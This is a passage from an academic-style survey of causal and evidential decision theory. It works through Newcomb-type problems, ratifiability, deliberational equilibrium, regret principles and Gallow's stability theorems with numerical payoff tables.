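The chooser is certain that the demon is right, and starts out 90% confident that it forecast option 1. EDT values the options at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. CDT values them at 1 and 0 if the chooser settles on option 1, and at 0 and 2 if the chooser settles on option 2. Neither pair matches EDT's values. Skyrms proves more generally that no model of deliberation makes the two theories agree from every coherent starting point, provided that the probabilities of the states given each option change continuously and the chooser never becomes vulnerable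 to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Both options here are ratifiable, and the decision is self-reinforcing, meaning that each option looks better the more confident the chooser is of taking it. Ratifiability doesn't help the chooser decide between the options, even though the chooser is certain to get twice as much from option 2. CDT favours option 1 on the starting probabilities, by 0.9 to 0.2.

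### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as Death's appointment book had said all along. Suppose that the traveller knows about the book, that Death wrote the entry weeks ago, and that its forecasts are 99% reliable. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives survival a value of 10 and the journey a cost of 1:

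| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Given that the traveller stays, Death is in Damascus with probability 0.99. Staying is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, and fleeing is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 1 = 8.90. Given that the traveller flees, the probabilities are reversed.

| | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
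| Supposing the traveller stays | 0.10 | 8.90 |
| Supposing the traveller flees | 9.90 | −0.90 |

Neither city is ratifiable, and the decision is self-undermining, because each city looks far worse than the other once the traveller has chosen it. EDT has no difficulty here. It assigns 0.10 to staying and −0.90 to fleeing, so it recommends staying and saving the cost of the journey. Yudkowsky and Soares also think staying is obviously right. They object that a follower of CDT who expects to stay, and therefore wants to flee, reasons as though Death could predict everything except this final decision.

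The case also limits what a follower of CDT can know about themselves. Skyrms proves that someone who knows they will maximise causal expected value, and knows how they would break any tie, must already give every unratifiable option a probability of zero. In Newcomb's problem such a person is certain of two-boxing before they begin to deliberate. In Death in Damascus nobody can have this self-knowledge, because they would have to give both cities a probability of zero.

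### The Psychopath Button

Gibbard and Harper were content to say that Death in Damascus has no stable answer. In 2007 Andy Egan argued that some self-undermining problems do have a right answer and that CDT misses it. In Egan's Psychopath Button, the chooser can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The chooser would like that to happen unless they are a psychopath themselves, and is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press. Wedgwood attaches these values:

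| | The chooser is a psychopath | The chooser is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the chooser is a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected value of −90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 100p. Refraining is worth 0. CDT therefore recommends pressing whenever p is below 0.1. Someone who does not expect to press might well put p at 0.05, which makes pressing worth 5.

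Egan and Wedgwood both find it clear that this person should not press the button, because pressing it would be overwhelming evidence that the person is a psychopath and is about to die. Egan thinks the problem is that CDT can endorse an option that the chooser, on taking it, confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

### Two failures of the requirement

According to *Back to ratificationism?*, a popular answer to such problems in the early 1980s was to add ratifiability to CDT as a further requirement. In the Psychopath Button, this would rule out both pressing and refraining. On the supposition that the chooser presses, pressing is worth −90 and refraining is worth 0. On the supposition that they refrain, they are not a psychopath, so pressing would be better, with a value of 10. Wedgwood rejects the requirement because it leaves no permissible option in a problem that has a sensible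 answer.

The choice the Frustrater offers between two boxes and a $40 envelope has the same feature. If its forecasts are always right, a chooser who takes either box should expect the other to hold $100, and one who takes the envelope should expect $50 in each box. No option is ratifiable, but taking the envelope leaves the chooser $40 better off than taking a box, which would be empty.

A two-step rule avoids this difficulty. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) describes a version in which the chooser first discards the unratifiable options, unless every option is unratifiable, and then takes the remaining option that EDT values most. The rule recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, taking the envelope against the Frustrater, and not pressing the button.

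It goes wrong when the only ratifiable option is a poor one. Suppose that a predictor who is always right has forecast one of three options:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $100 | $90 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $0 | $10 |

Neither A nor B is ratifiable, because on the supposition that the chooser takes one, the other would pay $10 more. C is the only ratifiable option, because on the supposition that the chooser takes it, A and B would pay nothing. The two-step rule therefore gives the chooser $10 when they could have had $90, and giving up $80 to avoid a $10 shortfall hardly seems worthwhile.

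The result is worse if the $10 in the table becomes $0. C then pays nothing in any state, and A and B weakly dominate it. But C remains the only ratifiable option, since all three options pay nothing if the predictor forecast C. Skyrms mentions a two-player game with the same defect, where each player's only ratifiable option is weakly dominated by both of that player's other options.

### Mixed options

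One repair is to add mixed options, which are plans to let a chance device choose among the ordinary or "pure" options with fixed probabilities. If the journey to Aleppo cost nothing, the traveller could toss a fair coin to decide whether to go. If Death cannot foresee how the coin will land and is equally likely to be in either city, then tossing the coin, staying and fleeing are all worth 5, so tossing the coin is ratifiable.

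The repair depends heavily on what the predictor can do. Skyrms notes that the demon might foresee the result of the randomising, or that the chooser will randomise, and that the drawbacks of using the device might outweigh its benefits. In a variant due to Paul Weirich, Death punishes randomisers by breaking off its schedule to find them wherever they are. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, warns more generally against claiming to solve a decision problem by adding options it did not contain.

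CDT also never strictly prefers a mixed option to every pure option. When the probabilities of the states are held fixed, a mixed option's causal expected value is a weighted average of the values of the pure options in the mixture. That average cannot exceed the largest of those values, so a mixed option can at most tie with the best pure option.

### Deliberation that ends in equilibrium

A second repair keeps the menu of options fixed and tracks how the chooser's beliefs change during deliberation. It uses Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Fusco used against Elga's theorem. Deliberation reaches an equilibrium when recalculating no longer changes the probabilities the chooser assigns to the options.

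In Death in Damascus with the costly journey, let q be the traveller's probability for staying. The probability that Death is in Damascus is d = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q. The causal expected value of staying is 10(1 − d), and that of fleeing is 9d − (1 − d) = 10d − 1.

| Probability of staying (q) | Probability that Death is in Damascus (d) | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
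| 0.900 | 0.892 | 1.08 | 7.92 |
| 0.200 | 0.206 | 7.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.551 | 0.550 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

A traveller who is 90% sure of staying finds fleeing much better and becomes more inclined to flee, while one who is 80% sure of fleeing becomes more inclined to stay. The two options have equal value when 10(1 − d) = 10d − 1, which gives d = 0.55. Solving 0.01 + 0.98q = 0.55 gives q ≈ 0.551, so the probability of fleeing is about 0.449. Khan's figure for fleeing is 0.474, which does not fit these payoffs. Death has to be somewhat more likely to be in Damascus than in Aleppo, because otherwise the journey would not be worth making.

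Philosophers disagree about what the chooser should do at equilibrium. In Skyrms's model, the traveller has only the pure options and may remain undecided. Schwarz discusses the view that this is the right result because decision theory's main purpose is to recommend a state of decision or indecision, not an act. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and that acting with these option probabilities amounts to performing the corresponding mixed option. James Joyce argues that choosers must consider all the relevant information they can get for free. This includes their own leanings, so they should not act until they learn nothing new from them. At that point the options are tied, and the chooser may pick either.

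Armendt explains that deliberation is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in Death in Damascus if beliefs change continuously, but a chooser who revises in separate steps may swing back and forth. With more than two options, a stable equilibrium may not exist, and some problems have several. In the example with options A, B and C, a chooser who thinks A and B equally likely, and gives C a probability of c, values A and B at $95 × (1 − c) each and C at $10 × c. C looks best if c exceeds about 0.905. Someone who starts out that sure of C will become surer and end with $10, while someone who starts lower will end up divided evenly between A and B.

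Egan's verdict on the button does not follow from equilibrium either. Pressing and refraining are tied when 10 − 100p = 0, so p is 0.1. If all and only psychopaths press, the chooser must then be 90% confident of refraining. On Joyce's view, they may pick either option, and on Arntzenius's, they press with a probability of 0.1. If a tenth of the people in this position press, and all of them are psychopaths, the whole group averages 0.1 × −90 = −9, while people who refrain get 0.

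The Frustrater is an even harder case for these views. At equilibrium the chooser is equally likely to take either box, and each box is worth $50, so taking the envelope is still impermissible on these views.

Simon Huttegger tried to use similar dynamics to complete Jeffrey's project. As an evidentialist deliberates, they learn more about their own beliefs and desires, which weakens the evidence their choice provides about the states. In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's chooser ends up taking both boxes. Khan found that this result doesn't depend on exactly how the evidence weakens, but that the result in Death in Damascus does. EDT therefore reaches CDT's answer in Death in Damascus only with further assumptions that Khan considers questionable.

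### Graded ratifiability

David James Barnett keeps Jeffrey's comparison but treats ratifiability as a matter of degree, so even when no option is ratifiable, some may fall short by less than others. With two options, A and B, the shortfall of A is U(B | A) − U(A | A), and the chooser should take the option with the smaller shortfall. An option with a negative shortfall is ratifiable by that margin.

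| Problem | Shortfalls | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopath Button | Press: 0 − (−90) = 90; refrain: 10 − 0 = 10 | Refrain |
| Death in Damascus | Stay: 8.90 − 0.10 = 8.80; flee: 9.90 − (−0.90) = 10.80 | Stay |
| Newcomb's problem | One box: $1,000; both boxes: −$1,000 | Both boxes |

This gives the intuition about the button a principled basis. Someone who presses it has made a mistake worth 90, judged by their own beliefs and values, while someone who refrains has at worst passed up a gain of 10. The calculation uses only probabilities conditional on the options, not the probabilities of the options themselves, so the method is stable in the sense of Gallow's theorem. With two options, it also agrees with benchmark theory when the benchmark is the average value in each state, because benchmark theory then scores each option at minus half its shortfall.

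With three or more options, a theory must specify what the shortfall is measured against. Measuring against the best alternative selects the envelope in the Frustrater problem, where the envelope falls short by $10 and each box by $100. But in the example with A, B and C, it still selects C, which is $10 ahead of its rivals, while A and B are each $10 behind their best alternative. Measuring against the average of the alternatives selects the envelope in the first problem and A or B in the second. Supposing the chooser takes A, for instance, A pays $90 and the others average $50. The drawback is that adding a bad option to the menu changes the average.

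### Whether Egan stops deliberation too soon

Joyce and Armendt deny that CDT needs a replacement. Armendt argues that Egan takes an endorsement that CDT makes at one time and applies it to a choice made later, after the chooser's beliefs have changed. Someone who puts the probability of being a psychopath at 0.05 has good reason, given that belief, to favour pressing. As they lean towards pressing, that probability rises, and once it passes 0.1 CDT favours refraining. CDT therefore never endorses pressing for someone who expects it to kill them.

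Unlike Arntzenius and Joyce, Armendt does not require the chooser to reach equilibrium first. CDT endorses whichever option has the highest causal expected value given the chooser's current beliefs, and it can be rational to stop deliberating early if deliberation takes significant time or effort. For someone who stops at 0.05, CDT endorses pressing. Armendt advises people who recognise a problem of this kind to "just pick", since further deliberation would only lead to a tie.

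Critics can accept Armendt's point about timing and still object that a permission that lapses when someone acts on it is not a permission. Schwarz points out that a rational follower of CDT could not decide to push the button, because once they had decided, refraining would have a much higher expected value. They could not decide against pushing it either. Spencer builds the objection into his account of permissibility, which requires a permissible option to stably maximise the relevant quantity. Since no option in a self-undermining problem stably maximises causal expected value, he concludes that something else must determine what is permissible there.

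Armendt replies that CDT updates its endorsement in light of new information rather than retracting it, just as a good adviser stops recommending an umbrella when the forecast improves. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does less to show that the first endorsement was useful, because the new information in this case is that the client is following the advice. An adviser who withdraws the recommendation whenever the client reaches for the umbrella has not helped the client decide.

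Armendt also questions the intuition. A person who concludes that they should refrain has stopped after one step of deliberation. If they continued, they would notice that refraining is evidence that they are not a psychopath, which makes pressing look better again. Joyce suggests that loss aversion may explain why people stop there. But graded ratifiability gives a reason to stop there that doesn't depend on fatigue or bias, because someone who refrains expects to gain much less by switching than someone who presses.

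Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT, so anyone unpersuaded by Newcomb's problem should be unpersuaded by them too. In both Newcomb's problem and Egan's button case, people who make the evidentialist's choice do better on average, and a causalist who dismisses that fact in the first can dismiss it in the second. But the two problems differ in ratifiability. Two-boxers still prefer both boxes after learning what they have chosen, whereas someone who learns that they are about to press the button would prefer not to.

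## No-regret principles

It seems irrational to do something one foresees regretting. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) turned this thought into a condition on decision theories. The condition, that rational people cannot foresee regretting their decisions, is called Piaf's maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. Arntzenius argued that EDT and standard CDT both violate it, in different kinds of cases.

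The maxim concerns only regret that the chooser can foresee. A homeowner who insures against fire and never has one may wish they had kept the premium, but when they bought the policy they could not have known there would be no fire. The minimax regret rule does count possible regrets of this kind, because it is based on how far each option could fall short of the best one in any state, however improbable. Ratifiability concerns foreseen regret, but only the regret that comes from learning what one has chosen. Learning other facts, such as the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, can also bring regret.

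### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius's exact principle copies one about belief from Bas van Fraassen. Belief Reflection says that a person's probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Someone who thinks that tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave them 80% or 40% confident of rain should be 60% confident now. Desire Reflection says the same about how desirable something is:

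D₁(X) = E₁(D₂(X))

D₁(X) is the desirability of X now, D₂(X) is its desirability at a later time, and E₁ is the chooser's present expectation. The principle allows tastes to change, so a person may like bananas today and know that they will like oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that lunch.

Arntzenius needs only a restricted version, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that updating on new evidence alone should never produce a violation. In the argument for it, a friend shares your beliefs and values and then learns something more. The friend is not allowed to tell you what it is but can advise you how to act, and surely you should follow the advice. Your future self is like this friend if the only difference between you is new information.

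### EDT and the open box

In Arntzenius's first case, Mary faces Newcomb's problem and types her choice into a computer. She then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction, and she does not fully trust her memory of what she typed. Arntzenius uses prizes of $10 and $1. With the usual prizes and a 90% reliable predictor, EDT gives these values:

| | One box | Both boxes |
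|---|---|---|
| Before looking | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| After seeing the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| After seeing an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

Mary knows in advance that she will want both boxes whatever she sees. If p is her probability of seeing the million, the average later value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × p, which equals its present value only if p is 0.9. The average later value of two-boxing is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which equals its present value only if p is 0.1. No value of p meets both conditions, so EDT violates Weak Desire Reflection.

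CDT satisfies it if an option and a state together fix the outcome. Evidence can then change only the probabilities of the states, and by Belief Reflection the chooser expects these to stay the same on average. The chooser therefore expects the same of each option's causal expected value. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the proof still works if the states settle the chances and the chooser learns only about things that precede the act.

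### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Someone might object that it is too late for Mary to value acts she has already performed. Arntzenius has another case in which the news comes first. Mary, who follows EDT, must bet on each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A Yankees bet wins $1 or loses $2, and a Red Sox bet wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, the expected values are:

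- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70
- Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Just before each bet, someone who perfectly predicts the games and Mary's choices tells her whether she will win. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 to her and the Yankees bet $1; if she hears that she will lose, they are worth −$1 and −$2. Following EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 per bet, although EDT favoured the Yankees before she heard the prediction. She can foresee this reversal. Isaacs and Levinstein find in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that, in a related Newcomb problem, a follower of EDT would pay not to hear such news.

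Arntzenius offers the case mainly as a reply to evidentialists who object that causalists end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Here a follower of CDT treats the result of the game as the state, still values the bets at $0.70 and −$0.70, and gets richer by backing the Yankees. This depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the follower of CDT has no opinion about which bet they will choose. Someone who is certain they will back the Yankees and hears that they will lose their bet should conclude that the Red Sox will win, and CDT then favours backing the Red Sox.

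### Ahmed and Price's reply

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) raise two objections, one of which is that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe that their acts affect the past. A forum post, *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, raises a related difficulty. Suppose that the Yankees are going to win, and that a gambler would back the Red Sox on hearing "you will win" and the Yankees on hearing "you will lose". Either announcement would turn out false, so an infallible predictor could make neither. Mary doesn't face this problem because she backs the Red Sox whatever she hears. But what the predictor can truthfully tell her still depends on how she would respond, so it is doubtful that she should hold the announcement fixed when comparing the two bets.

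Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. The choice of population matters a great deal, as 100 bets of each kind show:

| | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | Average over all bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees bets | $1 each (90 bets) | −$2 each (10 bets) | $0.70 |
| Red Sox bets | $2 each (10 bets) | −$1 each (90 bets) | −$0.70 |

Yankees bets do better overall, but Red Sox bets do better after either announcement. In later work, Ahmed held that what is foreseeable depends on the chooser's evidence at the time of choice, which favours comparing bets made after the same announcement. The blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* replies that this standard presupposes EDT, because EDT is the theory that maximises expected return given the chooser's evidence and the option. Causalists would rather compare people who face the same facts outside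 their control. Among such people, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, but according to the post, this standard isn't neutral either.

The dispute over averages does not affect the objection about regret. Mary knows beforehand that her preference between the bets will reverse no matter what she hears, and this violates Weak Desire Reflection however the bets are grouped. A defender of EDT has to either find fault with the case or reject the principle.

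Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a case with no announcement about the chooser's success. The chooser sees a fair coin land and then picks Up or Down. A demon has reliably foreseen the chooser's strategy but has not seen the coin, and tries to use the chooser's pick to guess how the coin landed.

| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
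| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

Up is clearly right on heads. On tails, EDT assigns Down a value of 44, because the demon will have foreseen that choice and will guess correctly. It assigns Up a value of 34, because a demon who foresees Up on both heads and tails can only guess at random. A follower of EDT therefore picks Up on heads and Down on tails, which reveals how the coin landed, and averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT picks Up whether the coin lands heads or tails and averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

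EDT would have the better average if the prize were less than 60 instead of 400. But the prize is irrelevant to the decision on tails, the only case where the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot use average returns as an argument against CDT.

### Regret under CDT

CDT can lead to regret when the chooser learns what he has decided. In Arntzenius's version of Egan's button case, pressing is worth −100 to Johnny if he is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and refraining is worth 0. He thinks the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he refrains. CDT values pressing at 0.01 × −100 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Once he has decided to press, its value drops to 0.9 × −100 + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets the decision. If he decides to refrain, the value of pressing rises to 10, and he regrets refraining.

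Weak Desire Reflection still holds here. Johnny's starting probabilities imply a 1/90 chance that he will press, since 1/90 × 0.9 = 0.01. The average value that pressing will have once he has decided is then 1/90 × −89 + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9, which is its present value. CDT can therefore satisfy Weak Desire Reflection while violating Piaf's maxim, because Weak Desire Reflection concerns this average over the decisions he might make and Piaf's maxim concerns the regret that would follow each of them.

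Arntzenius's remedy is a mixed decision at equilibrium. On Arntzenius's tentative view, this requires no chance device, only certain option probabilities at the end of deliberation. For Johnny, equilibrium comes when 10 − 110p = 0, so the probability p that he is a psychopath is 1/11, and his probability of pressing is 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius prints 1/11 for pressing, and −80 instead of −89 above, but neither figure fits the stated values.)

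An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many options and states and the chooser's probabilities change continuously during deliberation. Arntzenius proves this with Brouwer's theorem, which implies that such a process leaves at least one assignment of probabilities unchanged. If there are several equilibria, an ideally rational person is in one with the highest value. In Skyrms's nice demon problem, this requirement selects the option that pays 2 over the one that pays 1.

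The drawback is that decision theory no longer assesses acts. It specifies how confident Johnny should be that he will press, but not whether he should press, and Arntzenius admits that this is odd. The approach also removes less regret than it seems to. Johnny has no regrets while he remains undecided, but if he then finds himself pressing the button, he has the same evidence as before that he is a psychopath.

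### Joyce's case for choosing what one will regret

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts that rational people deliberate until they reach equilibrium, but denies that they must avoid regret. His argument uses Egan's Murder Lesion case, in which you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because it would enrage him, and refraining is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while one in ten people without it shoot and always hit.

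Under CDT, shooting is initially worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Joyce says that acting on this figure before considering what your leanings reveal about the lesion would be like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one you hold. At equilibrium, your probability of having the lesion is 0.25, and shooting and refraining are both worth 0, so you may do either, although you know you will regret it.

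Joyce distinguishes two principles. The stronger forbids an option if you know that you will later have better evidence about its effects and will then think another option better. The weaker forbids it only if this knowledge lowers the option's current expected value below that of an alternative. Such knowledge usually has this effect. If an expert tells you that you will deeply regret eating a certain very hot pepper, you learn something about the pepper that makes eating it look worse right away. In Murder Lesion, the calculation already includes the prospect of regret. If the probability of having the lesion stays at 2/3 given that you shoot and 1/19 given that you refrain, your probability of shooting at equilibrium is 9/28, or about 0.32.

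| Decision | Probability of the decision | Value of shooting after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.32 | −16.67 | −5.36 |
| Refrain | 0.68 | 7.89 | 5.36 |

The contributions add up to 0, the value CDT gives to shooting. Joyce concludes that lowering that value further because you would regret shooting would be counting the same consideration twice.

You also have reason to distrust the regret. Regret after shooting would be warranted only if you have the lesion, and before you decide, the probability of that is 25%. Regret after refraining would be warranted only if you lack the lesion, and the probability of that is 75%. You will get better evidence only after you can no longer change your decision.

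This answers the charge of double counting well, but critics can question the weights. The regret that follows shooting contributes only 32% of its size because you think you will probably not shoot. Someone deciding whether to shoot may reasonably want to know how things will look if they do. If they shoot, shooting will look 16.67 worse than refraining, while if they refrain, refraining will look only 7.89 worse than shooting. Graded ratifiability recommends refraining because of this difference. Joyce holds that the two acts remain equally good even if the correlations are almost perfect, because nearly everyone who refrains passes up a chance to kill the despot.

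### Weaker principles

If every decision problem must have a permissible option, Piaf's maxim cannot be a general condition on choosing acts, because in some problems the chooser will regret every act. The maxim could be weakened to forbid a regretted option only when the chooser has another they would not regret, but an example from Anil Gupta, which Joyce discusses, counts against this. People inclined to smoke a cigar would be slightly better off with a cigarette and much worse off with nothing. People inclined to smoke a cigarette would be slightly better off with a cigar and much worse off with nothing. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off smoking either. Abstaining is the only option free of regret, but it would be crazy for someone with a strong urge to smoke to abstain for that reason.

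Joyce's weaker principle and Weak Desire Reflection avoid these problems, and causalists can accept both. Defenders of EDT can accept only a conditional version of reflection, which says that, on the supposition that an option will have value x once the evidence is in, its value now is x. The blog post *Desire Reflection* derives this from the corresponding principle about belief. In the open-box case, the conditional principle requires EDT to value two-boxing at $1,000 on the supposition that Mary will see an empty box, and at $1,001,000 on the supposition that she will see the million. Both EDT and CDT do this, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either theory.

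## Stable advice or the sure-thing principle

CDT's advice to Johnny about the button depends on how likely he thinks he is to press it, so the advice changes as he makes up his mind. EDT and graded ratifiability avoid this because they use only probabilities conditional on the options. But Gallow proved that such theories must violate either the sure-thing principle, which CDT satisfies, or another principle that looks even harder to reject.

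### What makes a theory stable

In Gallow's terms, a theory is stable if it can rank all the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state conditional on each option. The ranking must be complete, so that for any two options, at least one is as rational as the other. It must also be transitive, so that if A is as rational as B, and B is as rational as C, then A is as rational as C. Because the ranking doesn't depend on the option probabilities, a stable theory's advice cannot change merely because the chooser becomes inclined toward a different option.

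Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), gives a version of Death in Damascus that shows the difference. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and travel costs nothing. Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if the traveller goes there, but in Aleppo with probability only 0.6 if the traveller goes there. Combining the two tables gives the conditional expected values:

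| | Supposing the traveller goes to Aleppo | Supposing the traveller goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 4 | 9 |
| Value of Damascus | 6 | 1 |

CDT weights the columns by the option probabilities. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 9 − 5a and Damascus is worth 5a + 1, so CDT recommends Aleppo when a is below 4/5 and Damascus when it is above. A stable theory cannot use these probabilities. EDT and graded ratifiability both recommend Aleppo. EDT does so because going to Aleppo is worth 4 given that you choose it, while going to Damascus is worth 1 given that you choose it. Graded ratifiability compares how far each option falls short of the other, given that it is chosen, which is 2 for Aleppo and 8 for Damascus.

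Some people want stable advice because they object to permissions that lapse when someone acts on them, and Gallow objects similarly to prohibitions that lapse when someone violates them. Suppose someone must choose which of two embryos will develop into a person, and thinks that only the well-being of people who actually exist counts. Whichever embryo they choose, that person's good life will count and the other's will not, so each choice looks better once they have made it. If they expect to pick the embryo on the right, CDT forbids them from picking the one on the left, but no longer forbids it once they have picked it.

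Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) gives a different reason, which is that choosers control how probable each of their options is. A traveller who knows they are lazy and will probably stay in Aleppo should not treat that as a reason to go to Damascus, because they can make the forecast false by deciding otherwise.

Spencer and Wells require only that a chooser have "stable access" to the quantity a theory maximises, which is a weaker condition. A chooser has stable access if they can know of some option that it maximises the quantity, and could still know this on the supposition that they take it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that causal expected value fails this test in a two-stage problem called Newcomb insurance. Causal expected value passes in Skyrms's nice demon problem, because option 1 looks best to someone who is 90% confident of taking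 it, and still looks best if they do take it. But CDT is unstable there in Gallow's sense, since it would favour option 2 if the chooser were confident of taking that instead.

### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the principle in 1954 with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing the result. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells the story and gives a counterexample from Jeffrey. Suppose the election is for mayor, and buying would help elect the Democrat, who would be a disaster for the city. Buying before the vote could then be a terrible idea, even if it would be a good deal after the election whoever had won. The principle therefore needs the condition that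 the choice does not affect the event.

Gallow's version includes this condition. Let E be causally independent of the choice.

- **Sure-thing principle:** if A and B are equally rational supposing E is false, then A is as rational as B if and only if A is as rational as B supposing E is true.
- **Weak sure-thing principle:** the same conclusion holds if A and B lead to exactly the same outcome whenever E is false.

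Suppose someone offers you a bet on whether the world will end tonight. If it does, no money will change hands, so betting and not betting have the same outcome. Both principles let you ignore that possibility and consider only whether the bet is good if the world survives. The full principle also covers ties between different outcomes, such as a bet that wins on heads and an equal bet that wins on tails.

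CDT satisfies both principles because it uses the same probability for E when evaluating each option. The causal expected value of each option is a weighted average of its value if E is true and its value if E is false, with the same weights for A and B. If A and B have the same value when E is false, any difference between their expected values must come from their values when E is true.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

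Gallow proves two propositions:

1. No stable theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, Risk Neutrality and Avoid Universal Uniform Domination.
2. No stable theory satisfies the weak sure-thing principle, Risk Neutrality and Ignore Universal Uniform Domination.

An option is universally uniformly dominated if every other option on the menu uniformly dominates it. Under the "avoid" condition, such an option is irrational. Under the "ignore" condition, an option is rational only if it would remain rational after the chooser removed a universally uniformly dominated option from the menu. "Ignore" implies "avoid" because a removed option cannot remain rational.

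Gallow's Three Doors case shows that CDT violates the "ignore" condition. Door X costs the chooser $100, and door P pays $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw X, and nothing otherwise.

| | Predictor foresaw P | Predictor foresaw Q | Predictor foresaw X |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Q | $0 | $0 | $101 |
| X | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

If x is the chooser's probability for taking X, the causal expected value of Q is $101 × x, which exceeds $100 when x is above about 0.99. CDT then requires a chooser who is nearly certain of taking X to take Q, but anyone who takes Q gets nothing. If X were not an option, the chooser would know that Q was empty, and CDT would require P. Gallow thinks that people who want stability should instead reason that X is out of the question and that, as long as they avoid it, P pays $100 and Q pays nothing.

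Risk Neutrality applies to choosers who value a 50% chance of $100 exactly as much as $50. It requires a stable theory to rank their options the same way if known amounts replace expected ones. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, for example, taking one box and taking both have expected values of $900,000 and $901,000 supposing the chooser takes one box, and $100,000 and $101,000 supposing they take both. The theory must rank the options as it would if an infallible predictor had arranged for them to pay exactly those amounts.

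It follows that only conditional expected values matter. If two decisions have the same table of conditional expected values, replacing the expected amounts with known ones turns both into the same third decision, so the theory must rank the options the same way in all three.

### The first proof in three games

Gallow's proof uses algebra that one can turn into three games. In each, the chooser takes box A or box B, and is neutral about risk. In the basic game, an infallible predictor has put $100 in the box the chooser will not take:

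| | Supposing the chooser takes A | Supposing the chooser takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $0 | $100 |
| Value of B | $100 | $0 |

Swapping the names of the boxes leaves the table unchanged, and a stable theory's ranking depends only on the table. Since that ranking is complete, the theory must rank A and B as equally rational.

In the biased game, there was a 10% chance that a host put the $100 in A, whatever the chooser was going to do. Otherwise the predictor filled the boxes as before.

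| | Host stepped in | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Value of B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Probability if the chooser takes A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probability if the chooser takes B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Supposing the host stepped in, A is better, because B is universally uniformly dominated. Supposing the host did not, the chooser is playing the basic game, so A and B are equal. The sure-thing principle therefore requires A to be better overall. The conditional expected values are:

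| | Supposing the chooser takes A | Supposing the chooser takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10 | 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $100 = $100 |
| Value of B | 0.1 × $0 + 0.9 × $100 = $90 | $0 |

In the split game, the host acted only if the predictor foresaw A, and then had a 20% chance of putting $50 in each box.

| | Host split the money | Predictor foresaw A, no split | Predictor foresaw B |
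|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $50 | $0 | $100 |
| Value of B | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| Probability if the chooser takes A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability if the chooser takes B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

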